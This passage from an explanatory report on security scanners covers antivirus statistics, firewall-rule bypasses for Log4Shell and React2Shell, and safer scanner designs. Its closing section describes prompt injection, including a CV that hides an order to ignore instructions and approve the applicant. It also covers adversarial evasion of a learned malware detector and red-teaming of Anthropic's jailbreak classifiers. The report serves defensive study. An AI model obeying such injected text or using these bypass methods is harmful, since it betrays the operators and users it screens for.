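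The two companies disagreed about whether McAfee's products were getting safer. McAfee said its count of vulnerabilities had peaked in 2005. n.runs listed nine reports to McAfee of flaws it had not yet fixed, the oldest from February 2006, and pointed out that McAfee's count omitted them. A vendor that is slow to fix its flaws can therefore look safer in such statistics than one that fixes them promptly. Danchev (2008), in *vulnerabilities in antivirus software*, complained that customers suffer when researchers and vendors can't agree on what counts as a vulnerability.

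Both sides had a commercial interest, since McAfee sold antivirus software and n.runs was promoting aps-AV, a product meant to protect customers from flaws in antivirus software. In a later statement, which David posted to the Full Disclosure mailing list, n.runs said that better programming would reduce the number of flaws but never remove them all. It recommended confining untrusted code so strictly that its flaws would not matter. In the worked example, this would reduce the loss from a takeover rather than its probability.

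### Infection rates with and without antivirus software

The largest comparison comes from Microsoft, which distributes a free tool that removes common malware from Windows computers every month. The tool also reports whether the computer is running up-to-date antivirus software, if the administrator has agreed to share data. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14* (Alyias, Henry and colleagues, 2013) used these reports for the second half of 2012. About 24% of the computers had no such protection. Each month the tool removed malware from 11.6 to 13.6 of every 1,000 unprotected computers, but only 1.4 to 3.8 of every 1,000 protected ones. On average, the unprotected computers were 5.5 times as likely to be infected.

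The ratio varied widely:

| Computers | Infection rate without protection, relative to the rate with it |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.6 times |
| Windows XP | 3.7 times |
| Finland | 8.6 times |
| Pakistan | 11.7 times |
| Georgia | 14.0 times |
| Windows 8 | 16.2 times |

In South Korea, two malware families infected similar proportions of protected and unprotected computers, so a scanner's benefit depends on whether it detects the malware circulating at the time.

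Alyias and colleagues concluded that installing antivirus software can reduce infections by more than 80%, which is what the ratio implies if the software caused the whole difference (1 − 1/5.5 = 82%). But some malware switches off antivirus software, so a computer that was protected when it became infected may appear in the data as unprotected.

Using rounded averages, a population of 100,000 computers would include about 300 infected computers without protection and 175 with it. If malware had switched off the protection on about 190 of those 300, the protected and unprotected groups would originally have had the same infection rate. Microsoft did not report how often this happened. A share of more than 60% seems high, but even a much lower share would considerably reduce the estimated benefit.

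People who go without protection also behave differently from those who have it. Windows 8 came with antivirus software switched on, so many of its unprotected users had presumably switched it off. On Windows 8, Microsoft's products detected Keygen, a family of tools for using pirated software, more often than any other family. Alyias and colleagues suggest that some people disabled their antivirus software to run these tools. They would probably pick up more malware than average even with a scanner.

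Computers with expired antivirus software provide a better comparison, because a lapsed subscription is usually an oversight. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives infection rates for Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside company networks, including home computers. The rate was 0.6% with up-to-date software, 2.2% with expired software and 2.4% with none. Malware can disable a scanner but does not make its subscription expire, so infection is less likely to have caused the lack of protection here. People who forget to renew may also neglect other updates, but a nearly fourfold difference is good evidence that current antivirus software prevents common infections.

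Microsoft used this result to urge people to renew. It also shows that running an expired scanner may not be worth the risk. The scanner prevents hardly any infections, but its parsers may still open every incoming file without receiving fixes for their own flaws.

All these figures probably make antivirus software look more effective than it is, because Microsoft's tool looks only for selected, widespread families of malware, which antivirus vendors know well. A computer still counts as protected and clean if a rare piece of malware gets past both the scanner and the tool, or if an attacker has taken over the scanner.

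A study by the security company SurfRight had the opposite bias. Over 55 days in late 2009, more than 107,000 people scanned their computers with its product. The product found infections on 32% of the computers with up-to-date antivirus software and 46% of those without, a ratio of only 1.4. But people often run an extra scanner because they already suspect an infection, so the protected group included unusually many computers whose antivirus software had already failed.

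### A field study of fifty laptops

*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) followed individual users instead, much as a medical trial follows patients. Fifty people in Montreal bought identical laptops with Trend Micro's antivirus software and used them as they liked for four months. The researchers examined each laptop every month for infections the software had missed.

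The software detected malware on 19 of the laptops (38%). On ten laptops, the researchers also found unwanted programs that the software had not detected. Most of these were browser toolbars and adware, but one was a fake antivirus program that closed other applications and demanded payment.

The paper suggests that almost half of new computers would become infected within four months without antivirus software. This goes beyond the evidence, because the study had no comparison group without a scanner. Some of the detected files might never have run, and some users might have been more careful if they had known they were unprotected.

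The study is more useful as a check on laboratory tests. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) reports that Trend Micro's software detected 95 threats and missed 20, a detection rate of 83%. Excluding programs that were merely unwanted, the rate was 92%. Two commercial laboratories had given the software 98% and 99% for the same period. Trend Micro helped pay for the study, which makes its lower figures more credible.

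The study also found that users with more computer expertise had about 5.5 times the odds of encountering malware, although with only nine experts in the sample, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 30. If experts are also more likely to install a scanner, a simple comparison of people with and without one would underestimate its benefit.

Surveys also miss infections that people don't know they have. When the researchers asked users whose laptops contained a missed threat, eight had noticed something odd and seven had not. People with scanners may report more infections even if they have fewer, because the scanner alerts them to malware they might otherwise not notice.

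In 2018 Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues knew of no other published field experiment of this kind on antivirus products. They describe later studies of Microsoft's data from millions of computers, which found that antivirus performance varied with the user, the environment and the type of malware. A new comparison with unprotected computers would be harder to interpret than the one from 2012, because Windows now turns protection on by default and the people without it are a small and unusual group.

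### Estimating the harm that scanners add

Evidence of added harm is harder to turn into a rate. Counting the security products in CISA's catalogue of flaws for which it has evidence of attacks wouldn't give one, because each flaw gets a single entry however many organisations were attacked through it, and the catalogue doesn't list how many customers each product has. A popular firewall may also have more entries than an obscure one only because attackers have more reason to study it.

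Many breach reports and insurance statistics also group scanners with remote-access devices, such as the VPN appliances that let employees connect from home. An attacker can log in to a VPN with a stolen password without exploiting a scanner. Many firewalls include a VPN, so a break-in through a firewall may not involve the code that inspects traffic.

Insurers can in principle calculate the claim rate among customers who use a particular appliance. But organisations that buy expensive appliances tend to be larger and more attractive to attackers, and they may be better at detecting a break-in. Those that manage an old appliance themselves may neglect other parts of their security too. A higher claim rate among a product's owners is a reason to examine the product, but not proof that it caused the claims. Insurers also have a commercial interest in the result if they sell security services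 or want customers to replace products that lead to claims.

The Barracuda campaign is one of the few cases where we can estimate the share of devices affected. About 5% of active gateways showed signs of a break-in after roughly eight months. In the worked example, a 5% probability of takeover would cost $25,000 a year and turn the privileged scanner's benefit into a net loss of $11,000. But the campaign is well known because it was so serious. The average risk across all mail gateways and years must be much lower, and nobody can calculate it from the cases that made the news.

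### Log4Shell

Emergency firewall rules offer a different kind of test, because vendors add them to many websites at once while attackers are trying to exploit a known flaw. Vendors did this for Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to keep logs. If a program logged text containing an expression that began with `${jndi:`, Log4j could fetch code from an address in the expression and run it. Visitors control much of what a website logs, such as the name of their browser.

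Firewall vendors quickly released rules that looked for this expression. But Log4j also evaluated expressions inside other expressions. It turned `${lower:j}` into the letter j, so an attacker could write `${${lower:j}ndi:` and avoid the exact text in the rule. Attackers were using such variants within days, and vendors had to keep extending their rules. The rules also could not protect a program that received the text in a way that bypassed the firewall, such as in an email or a file.

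### React2Shell

Firewall vendors had more warning of React2Shell, a flaw in the React web framework that became public in December 2025. React can run part of a website's code on the server. The server accepted structured data from visitors without properly checking its types, so an attacker could run code on it with a single request, without logging in.

Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November. Meta and Vercel, which makes the React-based framework Next.js, told firewall vendors about it before the public announcement on 3 December. Cloudflare had its firewall rules running for all customers, including those on free plans, by the evening of 2 December (Cloudflare, 2025). It saw no attempts to use the flaw before the announcement, and by then corrected versions of React were available.

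Davidson and sylvie, the research partners who knew the flaw best, got past the rules in less than a day. According to sylvie, Cloudflare at first blocked their exploit, and they spent about ten hours looking for another way to write it. Sylvie then remembered that many firewalls read only the beginning of a request, a shortcut that whisker had exploited in 1999. Cloudflare read only the first 128 KB on its free plan, while Next.js accepted 1 MB by default, so they got the exploit through by putting about 500 KB of meaningless text in front of the suspicious part. The same method, with different amounts of padding, also worked against sites that probably had paid plans.

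Davidson passed this on to Cloudflare that night. Two days later, Cloudflare's work on raising the limit led to the outage of 5 December (Cloudflare, 2025). That outage counts as a harm of having the scanner, since work on it took customers' websites offline.

The rules may also have done less visible harm, because a rule that describes an attack precisely enough to block it can help someone reconstruct it. The first working exploit from anyone else appeared about 30 hours after the announcement. According to sylvie, people who worked alongside its author said that the firewall rules Amazon had published gave them a big clue.

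JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) reports that many groups were using the flaw within a few days. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counted nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality, some with built-in firewall bypasses.

### Vercel's bounty for bypasses

Vercel tested its firewall by offering $50,000 for each new way around it, and 116 researchers took part over about a week. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) says the company paid out more than $1 million and updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports 20 unique techniques, while sylvie says Vercel paid for 23.

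Some of the bypasses relied on differences in parsing. One bypass by sylvie and Davidson exploited a difference between the firewall's pattern and JavaScript. Two more wrapped the data in extra layers of JSON, which the application decoded but the firewall did not. Others assembled a forbidden word from harmless pieces after the request had passed the firewall. *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, by maple3142 and Ginoah, describes ten bypasses, five of which exploited differences in how programs parse web requests.

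The bounty shows that a rule written by people who understood the flaw, with several days' notice, still had at least 20 holes. It does not show how many were left. Sylvie, who worked with Davidson, thought they could have found more by trying general firewall tricks earlier. But few criminals would spend twelve hours on a single bypass, as the pair did, when they could attack a site without a firewall.

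### How much the rules blocked

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that the company's rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December. This figure greatly overstates the number of attacks prevented. Several of the ten most common labels on these requests named Assetnote, a security company whose tools check websites for flaws. Many other requests must have gone to sites that did not use React or had already installed the fix. A fake exploit also circulated on the first day, and blocking it prevented no harm.

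Vercel's figure is more informative because it covers only sites with vulnerable versions of Next.js. Its firewall blocked over 6 million attempts to attack these sites, including 2.3 million in one day. Vercel also had a second defence on the servers, which could detect attacks that got past the firewall. Vercel said data from this defence showed that the firewall was "extraordinarily effective".

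A second detector behind the first is a good way to measure what the first misses, if the two do not miss the same things. But Vercel was judging its own product, and its earlier assurances had been too strong. Sylvie reports that Vercel's chief executive repeatedly said the firewall fully protected vulnerable sites while the pair could get past it and run their exploit. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* is more careful and says that firewall rules cannot guarantee protection against every variant.

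CyberScoop reported that by mid-December the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed attacks on more than 60 organisations. Estimating the benefit of the rules from such cases would require knowing how many victims had a firewall with the new rules, and how many similar organisations without one escaped.

### How much time the rules bought

The rules were most useful to organisations that installed the fix quickly. A Cloudflare customer who updated React on the day of the announcement had protection before any public exploit existed. In *CVE-2025-55182*, Godinho reports first observing attempts to exploit the flaw on 5 December, although Cloudflare reported some within hours of the announcement. A rule that lasted only a day or two could therefore protect such a customer for most of the time needed to install the fix.

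Many organisations took longer, and several days after the announcement CyberScoop reported that scans had found vulnerable code at more than 165,000 internet addresses. Unpatched sites depended on vendors finding each new bypass before attackers used it. Microsoft took a similar approach with its Azure firewall. In *Protect against React RSC CVE-2025-55182 with Azure Web Application Firewall (WAF)*, yuvalpery (2025) promised to update the suggested rules as new variants appeared, and had revised the post several times by 8 December.

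Administrators could also block large requests to stop the padding trick, but the security company Miggo warned that this might break file uploads and long forms. Cloudflare, Vercel and Miggo all told customers to install the fix even if they had the firewall rules. In January attackers were still making 300,000 to 400,000 attempts a day against decoy systems run by the security company GreyNoise, so a site that relied on its firewall instead of the fix would have needed the rules to keep blocking attacks for weeks.

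## Tests of safer scanner designs

In the worked example of the two mail scanners, isolation cut the loss from a takeover from $500,000 to $20,000, but did not make takeovers any rarer. Developers can make them rarer by writing the parser in a language that prevents memory corruption. They can also rewrite the input, so that the scanner and the protected system have no room to interpret it differently. Each repair helps with some failures and leaves others alone:

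| Design | Takeover | Evasion | Loss of availability | Misuse of the scanner's powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process or disposable virtual machine | limits the damage | no effect | can confine a crash | no effect on actions that stay privileged |
| Memory-safe parser | prevents memory corruption | no effect | crashes and endless loops remain possible | no effect |
| Normaliser | adds a parser that attackers can reach | removes ambiguity in the formats it covers | adds a component that can fail | no effect |
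| Conversion to a simple format | limits the damage if the converter is isolated | discards hidden code without having to recognise it | adds delay | avoids it if nothing depends on signatures |

### Defender's sandbox

Trail of Bits' *Microsoft didn’t sandbox Windows Defender, so I did* (2017) describes how a researcher ran Defender inside an AppContainer, a Windows process that can do only what its developer allows. The researcher's tool could also run the scanner on a different computer.

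Microsoft released its own sandbox in October 2018. According to Microsoft, its engineers moved the riskiest work, such as parsing untrusted files and unpacking containers, into a restricted process. Work that needs access to the whole computer stayed in the privileged service. In outline, a scan then works as follows:

1. The privileged service notices a new file and asks the restricted process to scan it.
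2. The restricted process requests the parts of the file that it needs, and the service supplies them.
3. The restricted process unpacks and parses the data, then compares it with signatures that it can read but not change.
4. It reports the result, and the privileged service repairs the file if necessary.

Microsoft kept repair privileged because an attacker who had taken over the restricted process could otherwise alter a program in unexpected ways. It also chose not to let that process open files directly. Direct access would have saved copying but would often have required giving the process significant rights.

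Stevens (2018) explains in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* that an exploit inside the restricted process cannot reach the rest of the operating system. The attacker needs a second flaw to escape. But they could presumably still make the process report that a malicious file is clean. The sandbox also does not stop race conditions like those of 2026, which exploit the privileged service.

In 2018 Microsoft was gradually turning on Defender's sandbox for people who test early versions of Windows, but it apparently never became the default for everyone. Microsoft's current instructions tell administrators to turn it on with a system setting and restart the computer. The instructions don't state the default, but they explain that without the sandbox Defender scans files in the privileged process. A computer with the original settings is therefore probably as exposed to any unfixed parser flaw as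 it was in 2017.

Microsoft invited researchers to attack the sandbox but reported no results from such tests in its announcement. It also described several measures to keep scanning fast but gave no timings. Its argument for the design is still sensible, because an attack that needs two flaws is harder than an attack that needs one.

### Disposable virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A mail gateway could start a new one for each attachment, scan the attachment there and then delete the machine. An attacker who took over the scanner would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the gateway or the next customer's mail, which would be scanned in a different machine. If the virtual machine had no network access, the command in the TAR archives sent to Barracuda's gateways could not have connected to the attackers' server.

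Defender's restricted process, by contrast, can handle many files in a row. Microsoft said in 2018 that it might later use several such processes, assign files to them at random and replace them more often. That would bring the design closer to one that uses disposable processes.

The main drawback of disposable virtual machines is the time they take to start. If each one takes two seconds, hardly anyone will notice the delay to an email, but a program that opens 5,000 files would have to wait nearly three hours. Disposable machines therefore suit mail gateways much better than scanners that check every file on a desktop computer.

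### Chromium's rule of two

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a simple rule for deciding when code needs isolation. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. As Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* explains, code may have at most two of these properties:

- it handles untrustworthy input
- its language permits memory corruption, as C and C++ do
- it runs with high privileges.

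Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that processes untrustworthy input, is written in a memory-unsafe language and runs with high privileges. Many of the antivirus engines that auditors broke into had all three properties, including Symantec's, which unpacked attachments in the Windows kernel. A scanner has to read untrustworthy input, so its developers have to change the language or reduce the privileges. Chrome's own scanner for downloaded ZIP archives reduces privileges by parsing the archive in a sandbox, which sends a short, structured answer to the browser.

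Chromium does not fully follow its own rule. On Windows, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++ and parses a lot of untrustworthy data, but has no sandbox by default. Giving each website its own network process would limit the damage if an attacker took one over, but Chromium's developers warn that this would greatly increase the number of processes. They also acknowledge that the rule has prevented colleagues from releasing features.

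### Parsers in memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Java or Go, does not let a program write outside the memory reserved for its data. A memory-safe version of Symantec's unpacking routine would have stopped with an error before it overwrote other memory.

Most serious browser flaws involve memory corruption. By Chromium's count in March 2019, it was the obvious cause of all but about five of the project's 130 public critical bugs. That suggests the most a change of programming language could achieve, but it doesn't compare bugs before and after such a change.

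Chromium has since replaced its C++ JSON parser with one written in Rust, which the project considers safe to run with high privileges. On Android, this removed the need for a Java program that had vetted JSON before the C++ parser received it. That program was itself a small scanner, and it could in principle have read the text differently from the parser.

Rust still allows sections of unsafe code, which can corrupt memory. Chromium's rule requires these sections to be small, documented and simple enough for a person to verify. An antivirus vendor would also have to rewrite parsers for dozens of formats, or drop some of them.

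A memory-safe language does not protect against evasion. A Rust parser that relies on the false length in Jana and Shmatikov's TAR archive will skip the virus, as a C parser does. Rewriting a parser may create a new discrepancy if the new version handles some malformed files differently from the old one.

Using a memory-safe language doesn't prevent every takeover. Of the four known break-ins through inspection code, only the Witty worm clearly relied on memory corruption. Both of Barracuda's flaws were in code written in Perl, which is already memory-safe. A change of language would have fixed most of the flaws that auditors reported, but perhaps prevented only one of the four break-ins.

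Preventing loss of availability requires separate measures. Chromium lets privileged code use RE2, a library that searches text for patterns, because its developers have tested it against hostile input for years. RE2 does not backtrack, so the firewall rule that took Cloudflare offline in 2019 would not have overloaded the processors in the same way.

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus recommends generating parsers automatically from a formal model of the format. The generated parser should provably include every check the model requires. Using the same parser in the scanner and the application would also make evasion harder.

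### Rewriting network traffic

Most scanners cannot choose the application's parser, but those in the path of the traffic can change what the parser receives. ModSecurity passes on the original request, whereas a normaliser passes on a rewritten version, so that the scanner and the application get the same unambiguous input.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a normaliser to remove the kind of ambiguity that Ptacek and Newsham had described. It sits in front of the intrusion detection system and repairs packets before anything else reads them. For example, it can reassemble overlapping fragments and forward a single version, or drop packets with a wrong checksum.

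The normaliser can stop the `phf` attack by raising the counter that limits how far each packet travels. The inserted packets then reach the server too, so it also receives `pleasedontdetectthisforme`.

A normaliser that raises every packet's time-to-live counter breaks the tool that network engineers use to trace packets' routes, because the tool relies on low counters. Raising the counter can also let misdirected packets keep circulating, which the counter is meant to prevent. Handley and colleagues therefore treated each repair as a trade-off between removing an ambiguity and breaking something that people use.

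The normaliser is also a target, because it has to store the state of many connections and an attacker can try to exhaust its memory. After a restart, it has no record of the connections already open. Handley and colleagues' program could process 100,000 packets a second from memory, and they thought this meant a faster version could keep up with a 100-megabit link even during a flood of small packets. They looked for ambiguities by going through the packet header field by field, which is more systematic than collecting known attacks but is still the designers' own analysis.

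### HTTP-Normalizer

Akhavani and colleagues built a similar program, HTTP-Normalizer, for the multipart forms that had confused web application firewalls. It reads each form with a strict parser generated from the grammar in the internet standards. It stores the necessary parts in a structure that cannot hold obsolete or optional ones, then writes a new form from that structure. It rejects any request whose form is malformed or depends on an obsolete feature. In one example, it changes `multipart/FoRm-dAtA` to lower case, replaces tabs with spaces and removes an extra line ending.

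The researchers tested it on 63 requests that had got past a firewall, chosen from all 12 types of multipart trick. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. It also accepted all the valid forms they took from the test files of three software projects.

This is a good result for known tricks, but the claim in the paper's abstract that the program stops all the bypasses in the study is too strong. The program handles only multipart forms, and about 71% of the bypasses used JSON or XML. Akhavani and colleagues think the method would extend to those formats, which is plausible but untested.

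They also chose not to fuzz the normaliser. One of their reasons was that the firewall would block any request that slipped through, because it would not be among the bypasses they had found. This assumes they had found every bypass. An adaptive attacker would look for a request that the normaliser rewrites into something the firewall still misreads. A bounty like Vercel's would test for this much better than a fixed set of 63 requests.

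The valid forms came from test files, so they are weak evidence of whether a strict parser would reject requests from old phones and badly written shop software. The researchers did not measure how much delay the program adds. They describe it as a proof of concept whose rules firewall vendors could build into their products.

### Converting first and verifying afterwards

For files, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (not the Dutch centre with the same initials) recommended a more drastic kind of rewriting. It developed patterns for common security problems, including one for importing information from an untrusted source without importing malware, which Cybertzar (2018) dates to July 2018.

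Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* summarises how the importer transforms a complex file into a simple format, verifies the structure and meaning of the result, and prevents active code, such as macros, from running at the destination. The order matters because verifying a simple format takes much less code than verifying a Word document.

Plain pixels are about as simple as a format can be. Chromium recommends them for pictures: a sandboxed process decodes a PNG image into raw pixels, and the privileged process reads only those. The same method works for a one-page invoice that arrives by email as a Word document:

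1. The mail gateway copies the document into a disposable virtual machine without network access.
2. A program there draws the page as a picture. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch has 1,240 × 1,754 pixels, and each pixel needs three bytes for its colour.
3. The virtual machine sends out the width, the height and 6,524,880 bytes of colour.
4. A checker outside confirms that the width and height are within set limits, and that the number of bytes equals width × height × 3.
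5. Another program builds a new PDF from the pixels. The gateway delivers the PDF, withholds the original and deletes the virtual machine.

If the invoice contains a macro, the macro never leaves the virtual machine, so the gateway does not have to judge whether it is harmful and Cohen's proof is no obstacle. If the invoice exploits a flaw in the drawing program, the attacker controls what the virtual machine sends out. But every byte is a valid colour, so data of the right length cannot have a malformed structure. The attacker can still send a picture of a different invoice with their own bank account on it, but they could have written that invoice in the first place.

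The converter has a large attack surface because it must parse the entire original document. The design works only if the converter is well isolated and the checker and the program that builds the PDF are free of exploitable flaws. Those two programs are much smaller than the converter, so people can realistically review and test them.

The recipient can no longer search or copy the text, follow links, fill in forms, see tracked changes or check a digital signature, and a blind reader's screen reader has no text to read. Software can recognise the letters in the picture, but it makes mistakes. A spreadsheet loses its formulas, and the method cannot deliver programs. A ten-page contract takes up about 65 MB before compression.

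### Rebuilding files without losing their contents

Several companies sell a compromise called content disarm and reconstruction. The software extracts the text, pictures and layout from a file, discards the original and builds a new file of the same type. The new file is more useful than a picture, but the information that crosses to the safe side is more complicated, so it is harder to check. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) says that embedded data needs the same treatment, so a spreadsheet inside a Word document must be converted separately. Everfox warns in a guide to protecting uploads that a complex defence may itself have a flaw in how it handles unusual PDFs.

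Some products therefore do the final check in hardware. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes software that transforms the file and a configurable chip that verifies it. An attacker who takes over the software still has to get data past the chip, which performs a narrower task. Both companies sell these systems, and they argue from the design rather than from measured resistance to attackers. The NCSC has called for academic research to make security architecture more scientifically rigorous.

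The NCSC revised its advice in April 2026. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency is retiring the original import pattern and will replace it over time. According to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), six new design principles apply to new systems, with template patterns to follow. The change does not mean that file conversion had failed. The new guidance treats an import as a series of steps that gradually build confidence in the data, rather than relying on one appliance between two networks. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is meant for organisations whose attackers can find or buy unknown flaws and combine several of them, so a converter built for such an organisation must remain safe even after an attacker takes it over.

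## Experiments: language models as scanners

A signature engine or web application firewall applies conditions that people wrote. The OWASP Core Rule Set, for example, has about 700 rules, and Brandner (2026) notes in *Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* that a firewall typically runs all of them on every request. A language-model scanner instead calculates its verdict from weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set by training the model on a large amount of text.

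### From a web request to a verdict

The attack on the shop's search page became `shoes' union select password` after decoding. A language model could check it as follows:

1. The operator's software puts the request into a prompt, after an instruction such as "Is this web request an attack? Answer yes or no."
2. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers.
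3. The model passes these lists through many layers. Each layer uses the weights to combine a token's numbers with those of the tokens before it, so the numbers for `select` come to depend on `union` and on the apostrophe.
4. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. If "yes" gets 0.97 and the operator has set the threshold at 0.9, the scanner blocks the request.

The model has no explicit instruction to look for "union select", so it may recognise an attack that no rule describes. However, an analyst cannot correct a wrong verdict by editing one line.

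The model does the same kind of arithmetic on any text, so a false length field cannot make that arithmetic overwrite memory. But a separate parser has to turn a Word document into text before the model can read it, and that parser can have the same flaws that auditors found in antivirus engines.

### Instructions and data in one prompt

In the first step, the operator's instruction and the attacker's request become a single sequence of tokens. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a language model treats text in the material it reads as instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant for an interview.

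David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection is misleading. A developer can prevent SQL injection by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs that text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make prompt injection harder by labeling the untrusted text or training the model to give their own instructions priority, but David C thinks they may never be able to rule it out.

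A sentence in a file saying "this file is safe" might change a language model's verdict, and attackers have already tried this on real scanners. The sentence has no effect on a signature engine, which checks whether the file contains known patterns.

### Learned malware detectors

Antivirus companies used machine learning before language models became common. Cylance's PROTECT classified programs as malicious or harmless with a neural network, which, like a language model, calculates its output from learned weights. In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber showed that they could make the network classify a malicious program as harmless with simple additions that left the malware itself unchanged.

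According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the bypass worked on all of the top ten pieces of malware for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85%, and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. An attacker who evades a signature usually has to change the part of the malware that the signature matches, then start again for the next piece of malware. Here a single method worked on most files because the same network classified them all.

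Within three days, Cylance released a patch that added checks for tampering, strengthened the model and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised vendors to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. It based this expectation on experience with other neural networks, such as those for face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

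Later tests of learned detectors for web requests gave mixed results. The two machine-learning firewalls that Karakoc and Yilmaz tested did much worse than ModSecurity, while another detector caught nearly all the attacks in a fixed set whose disguises were chosen in advance. Cylance's product might also have done well against a fixed set, since Ashkenazy and Zini got past it by studying its model first.

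### Language models against firewall rules

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, compared four Chinese language models with ModSecurity. They used 117 attacks that worked on two websites built for security training, and 75 harmless requests:

| Scanner | Attacks detected, out of 117 | Harmless requests flagged, out of 75 |
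|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, default rules | 113 | 15 |
| GLM 5.2 | 115 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 112 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 112 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 111 | 23 |

The best model caught two more attacks than the rules did but raised twice as many false alarms, flagging two-fifths of the harmless requests while the rules flagged one-fifth. No shop could use a firewall that blocked even a fifth of its customers, so the harmless requests in this test were presumably harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

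In a separate test, the models identified the right type for 97–98% of the disguised attacks but only 91–93% of the undisguised requests, some of which were harmless. Layers of encoding can prevent a pattern from matching an attack, but here they apparently made the attack easier to recognise. Each model also labelled 91 of 92 disguised attacks as disguised, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the models gave the same label to about 60% of the undisguised attacks. They fully identified the disguise in only about half of the cases.

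A model can also describe an attack correctly and still let it through. Eight attacks got past at least one of the four models, but when Sun and colleagues asked for explanations, all four models explained four of those attacks correctly. The original prompt had asked whether the request was an *exploitable* attack, which depends on the application as well as the text. Answering therefore requires a guess about the application, which a firewall rule does not need. When given the same requests a second time, the models changed the attack type for 1–2% of them.

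Sun and colleagues repeated the first part of their study with 180 new requests and found a similar pattern. Working firewalls had already flagged most of the new attacks, so the test cannot show whether language models catch attacks that rules miss. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* provides some evidence that learned detectors can catch such attacks. Its classifier found 96.9% of SQL injections, compared with ModSecurity's 88% in the separate run with Burp.

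A company can also use a language model to write rules rather than judge requests. In *GenXSS* (Babaey and Ravindran, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 15 new rules for ModSecurity, which then blocked 86% of the script attacks that had previously got through. The rules were meant to stop those same attacks, so the figure does not show how well the rules would work against new ones. With this approach, the company pays for the model only when it needs a new rule, people can read the rule before using it, and a visitor's request never reaches the model.

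### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented language-model scanner in use protects another language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. Users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model answer anyway. A universal jailbreak, which works on nearly all questions in a field, is especially dangerous because someone making a weapon needs help with many steps.

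Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains models to detect such requests and answers:

1. Its researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions and answers of each kind.
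3. Other software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers train two classifiers on the results, along with harmless examples. The first checks the user's prompt. The second checks Claude's answer as it appears, and after each token estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If this exceeds a threshold, the answer stops.

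Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part. They were offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to use.

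In one report that at first seemed successful, the classifier had flagged the answer, but a programming error caused the system to send up to 128 more tokens. A learned scanner still depends on ordinary software to block what it flags.

A later version, which used smaller classifiers, was much more practical. Anthropic tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. Claude blocked 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They increased the computation required by 23.7%.

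Human attackers then did better than the automated test would suggest. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public demo for a week, challenging people to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants got feedback from a grader on whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

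### The cheaper successor

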